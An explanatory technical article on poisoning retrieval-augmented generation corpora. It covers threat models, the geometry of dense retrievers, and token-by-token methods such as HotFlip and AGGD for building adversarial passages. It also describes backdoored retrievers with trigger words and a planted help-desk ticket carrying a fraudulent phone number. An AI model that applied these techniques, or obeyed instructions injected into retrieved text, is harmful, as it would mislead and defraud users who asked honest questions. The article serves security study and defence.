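# Adversarial passages and prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation

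## Retrieval-augmented generation and its untrusted corpus

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model. Before the model answers, a program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for the few passages that best match the question and gives them to the model along with the question. Google's AI Overviews and the search service Perplexity do this with web pages, and many companies run chatbots that do it with their own files.

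Anyone who can add a document to the corpus may be able to put text in front of the model. That text can contain false statements, which the model then repeats as fact (knowledge corruption), or instructions, which the model may carry out although its user never gave them (indirect prompt injection). Both attacks require the search to retrieve the planted text. Attackers can arrange this by, for example, adjusting a passage piece by piece until the search program ranks it highly for many questions.

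Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They distinguished a model's parametric memory, the knowledge stored in its weights, from a non-parametric memory, which in their case was a searchable index of Wikipedia. One attraction of non-parametric memory was that it is easy to change. They updated the system's knowledge by replacing the index, without retraining the model. An attacker who edits the corpus relies on the same property.

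### One question from start to finish

For example, a company that sells home routers might run a help desk whose corpus contains the help articles its staff write and every ticket customers have sent in. A customer types, "My wifi keeps dropping, what should I do?"

Before a question arrives, the software splits every document into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. *CoverSynth* (2026) uses passages of at most 250 tokens, with neighbours overlapping by up to 50. A token is the unit in which language models handle text, and it can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a long passage mixes several subjects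 and obscures its main point, while a very short one loses the context needed to understand it. An attacker's document is split too, so the text that makes an attack work has to fit inside one passage.

A neural network called the passage encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) of fixed length. Karpukhin and colleagues used 768 numbers. The small encoder in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) produces 384, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096, according to *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025). When the customer's question comes in, a query encoder, which in some systems is the same network, turns it into a vector of the same length. This kind of search system, called a dense retriever, ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's.

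The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product. Multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} E_Q(q)_i \, E_P(p)_i$$

Here $q$ is the query, $p$ the passage, $E_Q$ and $E_P$ the two encoders, and $d$ the length of the vectors. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count:

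$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and the customer's question had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

| Passage | Vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help article on lost wireless connections | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ticket about a red light after an update | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
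| Refund policy | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Dot product and cosine agree here because every vector in the table has length one. If the red-light ticket's vector were 2.5 times as long, (1.5, 0, 2), its dot product would rise to 1.2, above the help article's, while its cosine would stay at 0.48. Weller and colleagues note that nearly all leading retrievers now scale their vectors to length one, which removes this advantage for long vectors.

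The encoders acquire their sense of similarity from examples. Karpukhin and colleagues trained theirs on questions paired with a relevant passage $p^+$ and several irrelevant ones $p_j^-$, adjusting the weights to reduce

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

This quantity shrinks as the relevant passage's score rises relative to the other passages' scores. It does not depend on whether a passage is true or who wrote it.

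The retriever returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages, the top-k. With $k = 2$, the help desk's model gets the article and the red-light ticket. A stranger could then file a ticket that echoes the customer's wording and gives a fraudulent telephone number as the support line. If that ticket scores 0.98, it ranks first and the red-light ticket drops out. Any score above 0.48 would have been enough to put the stranger's ticket in the top two.

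Older search programs compare words. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by adding up the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for repetition and passage length. An article about a "wireless connection cutting out" shares almost no words with the query "My wifi keeps dropping". Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the useful passage uses the word "villain". On real Google queries, their dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. Which method does better depends on the corpus, though. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both on the files of a simulated company. At about 512,000 documents, BM25 scored 50.5 on the benchmark's measure of answer quality and the dense system scored 29.9.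 The dense system used a small embedding model, so the gap may overstate BM25's advantage.

Many current systems run both keyword and embedding search. *CoverSynth* takes 20 candidates from each method and adds $1/(60+r)$ to a passage's score for each list in which it appears at rank $r$. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), an entry to a retrieval evaluation, fuses its rankings with the same constant. A passage ranked first on only one list scores 1/61 (about 0.016), while a passage ranked last on both scores 2/80 (0.025). Any passage found by both methods therefore outranks any passage found by only one, so a planted text with an excellent embedding but the wrong words is selected only if places remain.

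Finally, the software assembles the prompt by joining the company's standing instructions, the selected passages and the customer's question into one text. Lewis and colleagues simply placed the retrieved text and the input end to end. Like those in many systems, the instructions in *In RAG We Trust?* tell the model to answer only from the supplied context, and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that this step treats all retrieved text uniformly, so the staff's article and the stranger's ticket reach the model in the same form.

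The model then writes its answer one token at a time, computing each token's probability from the whole prompt and the answer so far. It also draws on what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A planted passage therefore competes with both the other passages and the model's learned knowledge.

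### Who can write to the corpus

Nearly anyone can often write to a public source. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate, which it describes as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The owner of a web page controls what a crawler finds there. An assistant that searches a mailbox can retrieve emails from strangers, and one that searches help desk tickets can retrieve whatever customers write.

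Company files look safer than they are. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) presents a corpus of roughly 500,000 documents for an invented technology firm, which tried to match the proportions of a real one. Chat messages make up 275,000 of the documents and emails 120,000. Wiki pages and other structured documentation, which somebody has presumably checked, make up only 5,000, or about 1%. Outsiders' text can most easily enter through emails, meeting transcripts and support tickets, which total some 136,000 documents, although many of the emails would be internal. Employees can write to almost all of the corpus, and Zou and colleagues count insiders among the possible attackers.

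*TriShieldRAG* (2026) observes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, which many of these systems use to store and compare vectors, does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The surrounding application has to enforce such rules, and some applications do. For example, if only two editors can change a corpus of official manuals, an outsider cannot add documents to it. Most attack papers assume that the attacker has write access. *ToxicRAG* (2026) states this assumption openly and does not address whether any particular deployment grants such access.

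Such an attack usually harms someone other than the attacker. In a jailbreak, the person typing tries to get forbidden output from the model. Here the customer with the faulty wifi asked an honest question, and the attacker had planted the ticket days earlier, so a filter that inspects users' questions will find nothing wrong. The ticket also stays in place and can reach every later customer who asks something similar, even if neither they nor the company ever deals with its author. Zou and colleagues mention typical motives such as steering shoppers towards a brand and spreading a false report that a company faces bankruptcy. Both schemes depend on other people asking the questions. Attempts to extract private documents from a corpus are different, because the attacker asks the questions.

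### Four questions about the attacker

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do. For RAG, four questions cover most of the threat model.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual assumption that the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. The poisoning rate is the share of the corpus made up of planted passages, and the rates in the literature are tiny. Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question among 2,681,468 clean ones, or about two in a million for each question. Such small numbers suffice because the retriever selects the k highest-ranked passages, so five passages that outscore everything else fill a top-5 list however large the corpus is.

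Attacks also differ in which queries they target. Some target particular questions that the attacker knows in advance. Others target any question about a topic, or as many questions as possible, so the attacker must prepare for wording they have not seen. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 64 attack papers and placed 31 in this broader class, which includes attempts to extract unknown records from a corpus.

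Attackers are white-box if they have the weights of the retriever's encoder, and so can compute gradients through it, and black-box if they don't. Researchers define black-box access differently. Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker query the retriever and see which documents come back, but Zou and colleagues do not. White-box access is often realistic, since many systems use a public encoder that anyone can download; Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG program from NVIDIA. They also appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, treat prior knowledge of the documents separately. This knowledge also helps an attacker, since a planted passage has to outrank those already in the corpus.

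The last question is how much access the attacker has to the language model. An attacker may have the model's weights, may only be able to send it prompts and read the replies, or may have no access and must write a passage likely to sway any model. Studies differ widely in what they assume. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) measured only whether its passages reached the top-k, so its main experiments involve no language model. *MIRAGE* (2025) assumes an attacker with a single document and no knowledge of the system.

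| Attack | Passages added | Queries targeted | Retriever | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Up to 500 in total | A broad range, including unseen ones | Weights and gradients | None involved |
| Zou and colleagues | Five per question | Known questions | Weights, or no access at all | No access |
| *ToxicRAG* | One per question | Known questions | No access | No access |
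| *MIRAGE* | One | Questions within the scope of a source document | No access | No access |

### Corpus, training data and retriever

Zhong and colleagues use the term corpus poisoning for attacks that change only the corpus and leave the weights of the retriever and the language model unchanged. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker slips altered examples into the data from which a model learns. The effect is stored in the weights, so it persists whether or not any planted document is present when a user asks a question. The attacker has to act before training, and Zou and colleagues consider this hard to do to a model that a company such as Meta or Google trains and releases. A company that finds a poisoned passage can delete it, but a poisoned model needs retraining or replacement.

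A third possibility is a backdoor in the retriever. The attacker trains an encoder to behave normally unless a chosen signal appears in the query, then publishes it for others to download. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) built retrievers that responded to a single word such as "author". They tested one backdoored system on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, and measured overlap with the correct answer using F1. Without the trigger word, the system scored 54.0, compared with 55.5 for the original retriever, a difference that few operators would notice. With the word inserted, the score fell to 25.6, even though the corpus was clean. Xu, Hua and Xiao argue that this attack suits victims who index scientific papers or official documentation, which an attacker can read but not alter.

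An attacker can also combine the two methods. Some backdoored retrievers respond to their trigger by fetching a document that the attacker has planted, which requires both a compromised encoder and write access to the corpus.

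## Why one passage can match many queries

In a broad attack, a planted passage has to score well on many questions the attacker has never seen. This can work because a dense retriever reduces each text to a single point in space, and one passage's point can lie near the points for many questions.

### One target vector in place of many queries

Write $\tau_q$ for the score of the passage now in k-th place for a query $q$, which a planted passage $a$ has to beat. If the attacker has a sample of $n$ queries, $q_1$ to $q_n$, the share of them that $a$ wins is

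$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{sim}(q_i,a)>\tau_{q_i}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, take this as the attacker's true goal, but it is hard to pursue directly. Computing the thresholds requires reading the corpus, which their attacker cannot do. The count also moves in jumps. A passage that improves from hopeless to nearly good enough still wins nothing, so the attacker gets no sign of being on the right track.

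They therefore maximise the average similarity instead, which is the objective that Zhong and colleagues had used for their adversarial passages:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\cdot E_P(a)$$

The notation means "the text $a$ that makes the expression largest". Because $E_P(a)$ appears in every term of the sum, it can come outside:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\cdot E_P(a) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E_Q(q_i)\right)\cdot E_P(a) = m\cdot E_P(a)$$

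The vector $m$ is the mean of the query vectors. A passage's average score over 100,000 queries exactly equals its score against $m$. The attacker therefore averages the query vectors once, then searches over tokens for text whose embedding scores highly against that single target. The same identity holds for cosine similarity if the attacker first scales every query and passage vector to length one.

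Ben-Tov and Sharif built a search algorithm, GASLITE, that moves a passage towards the mean query $m$. To check that closeness to $m$ is a fair substitute for the true goal of being retrieved by many queries, they tracked both while the algorithm ran. The closer a passage came to $m$, the more unseen queries on the same topic returned it in their top 10. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for optimising text, uses GASLITE in its corpus-poisoning tests.

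### Two queries in two dimensions

Two queries on unrelated subjects might have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The genuine passage for the first query is at (1, 0.1). The mean of the two queries is (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker plants a passage at (3, 3), which points in the same direction.

Under the dot product, the planted passage scores 3 on both queries, and the genuine passage scores 1 on its own query. The planted passage's vector is 45 degrees away from each query and scores higher only because it is longer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the planted passage scores $3/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.71, below the genuine passage's 0.995.

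If the queries are only 30 degrees apart, as two questions about the same product might be, a passage midway between them is 15 degrees from each and has a cosine of 0.966 with both. It would outrank a genuine passage 20 degrees from its query, which scores 0.940, but not one 10 degrees away, which scores 0.985.

| Angle between queries | Similarity | Planted passage | Genuine passage | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
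| 90° | Dot product | 3 | 1 | Planted |
| 90° | Cosine | 0.71 | 0.995 | Genuine |
| 30° | Cosine | 0.966 | 0.940 | Planted |

There is a general rule behind the cosine figures. When all vectors have length one, the best average score any passage can reach is the length of $m$, and that length depends only on how similar the queries are to each other. If $\rho$ is the average cosine between two different queries in the sample, then

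$$\lVert m\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If two queries are at right angles, $\rho = 0$ and the attacker's passage can have an average cosine of at most 0.71 with them. If they are 30 degrees apart, $\rho = 0.866$ and the limit is 0.966. For a large sample of queries the limit is close to $\sqrt{\rho}$, so it is about 0.5 for a thousand queries with an average cosine of 0.25 between them, and about 0.9 if that average is 0.81.

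### What makes a retriever easier to attack

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the same attack on nine retrievers and found large differences in how often it worked. They related the differences to the similarity measure, the geometry of the embedding space and the range of queries the attacker targets.

Zhong and colleagues point out that no direction lies close to a wide range of queries, so an attacker facing a dot-product retriever should mainly try to make the passage's vector long. Their passages against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled questions, had far longer vectors than ordinary Wikipedia passages. When they scaled every passage vector to the same length, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.0%. They do not report an attack redesigned for cosine similarity, so this result shows how heavily their passages relied on length but gives little evidence about how safe cosine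 similarity is in general.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight retrievers in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Only one of them, Contriever, used the dot product. Fifty planted passages reached Contriever's top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of unseen queries, depending on the dataset. For the other seven retrievers, the figure never exceeded 55%.

Yet the dot product alone does not make a retriever vulnerable. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, a single passage aimed at one topic reached the top 10 for 99.9% of unseen queries on Contriever, but only 29% on ANCE and 25% on mMPNet, which also use the dot product. Two cosine models, Arctic and E5, were more vulnerable than ANCE and mMPNet, at 51% and 43%. It is still unclear why an attacker can lengthen the vectors of some dot-product models and not others. In ANCE's case, the reason may be that its encoder ends with a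 normalisation step, which probably leaves little room to increase vector length. The optimised passages scored only 3% higher on ANCE than unoptimised text (719 against 698).

The formula for $\lVert m\rVert$ implies that an attacker does better when the targeted queries resemble each other. With a single query, the mean is the query itself, so a passage could in principle match it perfectly. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted individual queries on E5 with one passage each, the passage always reached the top 10. One passage aimed at a topic such as Harry Potter or mortgages reached the top 10 for 43% of unseen queries on that topic. Against general search queries, even 100 passages reached the top 10 for only 9.5% of queries. Attacks on a narrow topic are also more realistic, because someone who wants to discredit a public figure or sell a phone has little reason to appear in answers about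 anything else.

Some embedding spaces are anisotropic: their vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors. If directions were spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors would typically be about 0.04 in magnitude. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared unrelated toxic statements with search queries and found an average cosine of 0.685 in E5 and 0.016 in MiniLM, a small and very popular encoder.

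In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) measured the effect differently, by grouping a corpus into 500 topics and comparing the mean query of each topic with the mean of all queries. The average cosine was 0.466 in MiniLM (an angle of about 62 degrees) and 0.961 in a larger version of E5 (about 16 degrees).

A narrow cone raises the scores of genuine passages too, so it doesn't necessarily help an attacker. The toxic statements never reached E5's top 10, despite their cosine of 0.685. But a passage at the centre of the cone does gain an advantage. Each vector can be split into a part along the direction that all texts share and a part at right angles to it, which holds what is particular to that text. Suppose the particular parts of a query and its genuine passage have a cosine of 0.4.

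- In a wide cone, where every text has a cosine of 0.3 with the shared direction, the genuine passage scores $0.3^2 + (1-0.3^2)\times 0.4 = 0.454$. A planted passage pointing straight along the shared direction scores 0.3 and loses.
- In a narrow cone, where that cosine is 0.9, the genuine passage scores $0.9^2 + (1-0.9^2)\times 0.4 = 0.886$. The planted passage scores 0.9 and wins.

The planted passage's embedding lies at the center of the cone and has no topic-specific part. In a narrow cone, this lowers its similarity to queries very little. However narrow the cone is, though, a genuine passage will outrank it if the topic-specific parts of the query's and the genuine passage's embeddings have a cosine of 0.5 or more.

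**Hubness.** In spaces with many dimensions, a few points tend to be among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. These points, called hubs, arise without any attacker. Pathak and Sharma scored documents by the share of test queries whose top 10 they would enter, which is what an attacker wants to maximise. Among the 1,000 most hub-like documents in a corpus of 100,000 financial and biomedical documents, the median document entered the top 10 for about 0.11% of 5,571 test queries, or roughly six. A vector they optimised to match a single topic entered the top 10 for 21% of the test queries, and for 93% of those on its topic. Because this vector was not produced from text, the result shows what is possible in the embedding space, but not whether an attacker could write a passage that does as well.

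Penalising the vector for matching queries on other topics cut its overall share from 21% to 1.1%, but also cut its share on the target topic from 93% to 25%. Anisotropy would explain this, since a vector that moves towards one topic's mean also moves towards the overall mean. The exception was a small, self-contained set of COVID-19 queries, where a hub could dominate its topic while matching almost no queries on other topics.

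Hubs can be far stronger in images than in text, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but can change text only by whole tokens. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on systems that search for images with text queries. A single hub, made using 100 queries, ranked first for 84% of the test queries.

The evidence linking these properties to vulnerability is correlational. Retrievers differ in training data, size and architecture as well as geometry, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of cause to future work. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, also reports that more anisotropic encoders, including E5, tended to be easier to attack. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine similarity and poisoning success across seven retrievers, excluding Contriever because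 of its long vectors. However, they report a significant link on only one of three datasets, where those seven retrievers' success rates ranged only from 0% to 10%.

To test for cause, Li and colleagues also retrained a small retriever with a penalty on similar document vectors, which cut the average cosine similarity on a financial dataset from 0.801 to 0.139 without hurting search quality. The retrained retriever was no more reliable on misspelled or reworded queries. They did not run the poisoning attack on it, so nobody has yet shown whether spreading out the vectors would stop planted passages.

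### Choosing several passages

Each passage's embedding has only one direction, so an attacker who can insert several passages has to decide which queries each one should target. Suppose four query embeddings lie at 0, 10, 90 and 100 degrees. A single passage at their mean direction, 50 degrees, has cosine similarities between 0.64 and 0.77 with them. With two passages, at 5 and 95 degrees, every query has a cosine similarity of 0.996 with one of the two.

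The attacker's problem resembles the set cover problem in computer science, where the goal is to include every item using as few overlapping sets as possible. Here the items are queries, and each candidate passage "covers" the queries whose thresholds it beats. Finding the best cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Ben-Tov and Sharif's proof that the attacker's problem is also NP-hard has a gap. It requires a passage to score 1 with several different queries, but they define the problem with vectors of length one, so a passage can score 1 only with a query whose vector is identical to its own. The comparison is still a useful guide to methods.

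The standard approximation for set cover is a greedy algorithm. The attacker chooses the passage that is retrieved for the most queries, removes those queries, and repeats. This requires knowing the thresholds, and therefore the corpus. Zhong and colleagues instead used k-means clustering, which needs only the queries. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each query to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The attacker then writes one passage per group.

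K-means suits the task because its centres are the mean queries the attacker needs. For query vectors of length one, the total squared distance it tries to reduce can be written as

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{q\in G_j}\lVert q-m_j\rVert^2 = n-\sum_{j}|G_j|\,\lVert m_j\rVert^2$$

where $G_j$ is a group of queries, $|G_j|$ its size and $m_j$ its mean. Reducing the distance therefore increases $\lVert m_j\rVert$, the best average cosine a passage can reach in its group, with larger groups counting for more. In one of Zhong and colleagues' groups the questions were about basketball, and the passage that their search produced for it included the words "bulls" and "russell" amid a jumble of unrelated ones.

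One weakness of k-means as a covering method is that it assigns every query to a group, even queries that no adversarial passage could be retrieved for, whereas a greedy method can skip them. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means with several other clustering and greedy methods, using general queries from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search questions. K-means did best overall. On some retrievers, including MiniLM, a greedy method was better by about half a percentage point when the attacker had fewer than 100 passages, but that method had the advantage of access to the corpus.

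### The hypothetical perfect attack

To compare these methods quickly, Ben-Tov and Sharif skipped generating passages. They inserted each group's mean vector into the index as if it were a passage's embedding, then counted how many unseen queries retrieved it. They call this the perfect attack because they assume that an attacker can find text whose embedding matches the vector exactly.

Comparing GASLITE with the perfect attack helps separate two possible reasons for a low success rate. If GASLITE does badly where the perfect attack does well, the search for text has failed. If both do badly, the queries are too spread out for that number of passages. With ten passages on a single topic, GASLITE achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every retriever tested, so the differences between retrievers come mostly from their embedding spaces and only in small part from the difficulty of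 finding text. The simulated attack also runs fast enough to test numbers of passages for which the real attack would take too long. For general queries, its success kept rising past 1,000 passages (only about 0.01% of MS MARCO).

Despite its name, the perfect attack is not an upper bound on attack success, because maximising average similarity can miss a vector that exceeds the threshold for more queries. For example, suppose the two queries at right angles described earlier each have a cosine threshold of 0.9. The mean direction scores 0.71 on both, below both thresholds, while a passage aligned with one query exceeds that query's threshold. There may also be a better way to group the queries than k-means.

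In dot-product models, the length of a passage's vector also affects its score. The mean vector gives a direction but not a length, so Ben-Tov and Sharif scaled it to the 99th percentile of genuine passage vectors. A real attacker can exceed that length, and on a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, their actual passages did better than the "perfect" ones.

The simulation is too generous in one respect, because a vector in the index may not correspond to any text a person could type. When Pathak and Sharma converted their optimised vectors into 32-token passages, the passages' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.864 with the original vectors. The passages were valid token sequences but did not read as fluent language.

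## How an adversarial passage is built token by token

An attacker who knows the target vector still needs a string of real tokens whose embedding lies close to it. There are too many strings to try them all. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) puts the number of possible 30-token passages at about $10^{135}$ for a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens. Practical methods therefore start from some passage, change it a little at a time and keep the changes that help. They differ mainly in how they choose which changes to try.

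### Why text cannot slide along a gradient

Someone attacking an image search can calculate how much the similarity score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the process.

An encoder first looks up a vector for each token in a fixed table, then computes the passage embedding from those vectors. In BERT, which many retrievers are built on, the table has 30,522 rows, one per token, and each row holds 768 numbers. Every operation after the lookup is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute the gradient of the score with respect to any token's vector.

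Only the rows of the embedding table are tokens, so a step along the gradient can end at a vector that isn't a token. Suppose token vectors had just two numbers, the current token was at (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient there was (0.4, -0.2). Moving a quarter of the way along the gradient leads to (0.6, 0.45). The nearest token to that point is probably the one the attacker started with, so rounding to it undoes the step. Taking many steps before rounding doesn't help much either. By then all the vectors in the passage have drifted away from the table, and rounding changes every token at once, with effects on the score that the gradient did not predict.

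### HotFlip: estimating the value of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, avoided the rounding problem by considering only real swaps from the start. They used the gradient to estimate how much each swap would change the score, without making the swap.

Write $s(a)$ for the score of passage $a$, here its similarity to the mean query. Let $e_t$ be the vector of the token now at some position, $e_v$ the vector of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the score with respect to $e_t$. For a small change, the change in a smooth function is roughly its slope times the distance moved, so

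$$s(a_{t\to v}) - s(a) \approx g\cdot(e_v - e_t) = g\cdot e_v - g\cdot e_t$$

where $a_{t\to v}$ is the passage after the swap. This is a first-order estimate, because it uses the slope and ignores how the slope itself changes along the way. The term $g\cdot e_t$ is the same for every replacement at that position, so ranking tokens by $g\cdot e_v$ gives the same order. Zhong and colleagues use this shorter form.

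The estimate needs only one forward run of the encoder, to get the score, and one backward run, to get the gradient. The attacker then multiplies the token table by $g$ to estimate all 30,522 swaps at once. Measuring those swaps exactly would take 30,522 runs of the encoder for one position and about 1.5 million for the 50 positions of a typical adversarial passage.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did not have retrieval in mind. They attacked a program that sorted news stories into four subjects, and they swapped characters, not words. They described each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that character and 0 everywhere else. A flip from character $a$ to character $b$ then subtracts 1 from one slot and adds 1 to another, and the estimated change in the classifier's error $J$ is

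$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

This is the same formula in other notation. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row, so by the chain rule the derivative for slot $v$ equals $g\cdot e_v$. In one HotFlip example, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label for a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%.

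HotFlip was harder to apply to whole words than to characters because the altered sentence had to keep its meaning. The paper therefore allowed only replacements with similar vectors and the same part of speech. Under those rules, one or two swaps produced just 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. An attacker planting a new passage has no original meaning to preserve and can use any token in the vocabulary, so the method suits corpus poisoning better than changing words in existing sentences.

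### The search loop

Zhong and colleagues built their attack around this estimate. For each group of similar queries, the procedure is:

1. Start from a random passage in the corpus, with a length of 50 tokens.
2. Draw 64 queries from the group and compute the gradient of the passage's average similarity to them.
3. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
4. Rank the whole vocabulary by estimated gain at that position and shortlist the top 100 tokens.
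5. Put each of the 100 into the passage in turn, run the encoder and measure the real average similarity.
6. Swap in the best of them if it beats the current passage. Otherwise change nothing.
7. Repeat from step 2, for 5,000 rounds.

The condition in step 6 comes from the pseudocode in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025). In describing their own method, Zhong and colleagues say only that the best candidate replaces the old token.

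One round can be worked by hand with the two-number vectors from before. The current token is at (0.5, 0.5) and the gradient is (0.4, -0.2). Say the shortlist holds two tokens, "modem" at (1, -1) and "signal" at (1, 0). The estimated gain for "modem" is

$$0.4\times(1-0.5) + (-0.2)\times(-1-0.5) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$$

and for "signal" it is $0.4\times 0.5 + (-0.2)\times(-0.5) = 0.3$. The attacker then tries both in the passage, and suppose the encoder gives these results:

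| Token | Distance from current token | Estimated gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| modem | 1.58 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| signal | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The attacker picks "signal". Without step 5 they would have taken "modem" and gained a quarter as much. The estimate failed for "modem" because it assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way to the new token, and "modem" is more than twice as far from that point as "signal" is. For a smooth function, the error typically grows with the square of the distance.

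Real token vectors are far apart, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping one token for another. Su and colleagues found that the swap the gradient ranked first was actually the best only 9% of the time, though it was among the ten best 58% of the time. The gradient is therefore accurate enough to shortlist swaps but not to pick the final one.

Over 5,000 rounds, the procedure encodes about 500,000 candidate passages and visits each position about 100 times. The repeat visits matter because the encoder reads tokens in context, so the best token for position 12 may no longer be the best after position 30 changes. The search can still end at a passage that no single swap would improve but some pair of swaps would. The scores are also noisy because each round uses only 64 queries, and a swap that helps those may lower the average over the whole group.

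Several settings matter little. Starting from 50 copies of a placeholder token instead of a real passage lowered the success rate of ten passages against Contriever only from 98.1% to 95.8%. With 50 passages against a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO, success rose from 63.5% at 10 tokens to 81.6% at 20, and longer passages did no better. Zhong and colleagues also tried keeping a false statement fixed at the start of the passage and optimising only the text after it. This made the search much harder, because the fixed text pulled the embedding towards a subject unrelated to the queries. Ten such passages succeeded 59.6% of the time.

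### Faster rounds

Li and colleagues found that Zhong and colleagues' code took about four hours on an NVIDIA L40 GPU to produce one 50-token passage. The code spent most of that time computing a gradient for every pairing of the passage with a query and adding the gradients up, although a single gradient against the mean query embedding gives the same result. Li and colleagues cut the time to 15 minutes on the same hardware by computing the mean embedding of each batch of queries in advance and improving the batch processing.

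The original method was so slow that Li and colleagues ran it with 50 passages only once, although they repeated their smaller experiments with five random seeds. A faster method therefore makes the attack easier to measure reliably and less computationally demanding to carry out, and it allows a longer search. They tried between 1,000 and 20,000 rounds, and more rounds generally produced stronger passages, particularly when the attacker planted only one.

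With a single passage against Contriever, the faster version's success rate varied far more between random seeds than the original's, with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points compared with 2.7. The gap largely disappeared with ten or more passages. Li and colleagues attribute the extra variation to using one gradient instead of a sum over many. For the dot product, however, the two are mathematically identical when the batch is the same, so this can't be the whole explanation, and some other difference between the two programs is probably responsible.

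### Better candidates

A single backward run of the encoder produces the gradient at all 50 positions, but Zhong and colleagues' procedure uses the gradient at only one. Su and colleagues' method, Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent (AGGD), uses them all. Their passages have 30 tokens, and each round tests 150 candidates. HotFlip would take the 150 highest-ranked tokens for one random position, while AGGD takes the five highest-ranked for each of the 30 positions. Both need the same number of encoder runs, but HotFlip tests tokens as low as the 150th-ranked at a position where perhaps no replacement helps.

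If none of the 150 candidates improves the passage, AGGD's next round tries the tokens ranked sixth to tenth at each position, then the eleventh to fifteenth, and so on until one helps. It then returns to the top five. HotFlip doesn't track failed candidates, so it may draw the same position twice and test mostly the same tokens again, though with a fresh batch of queries each round.

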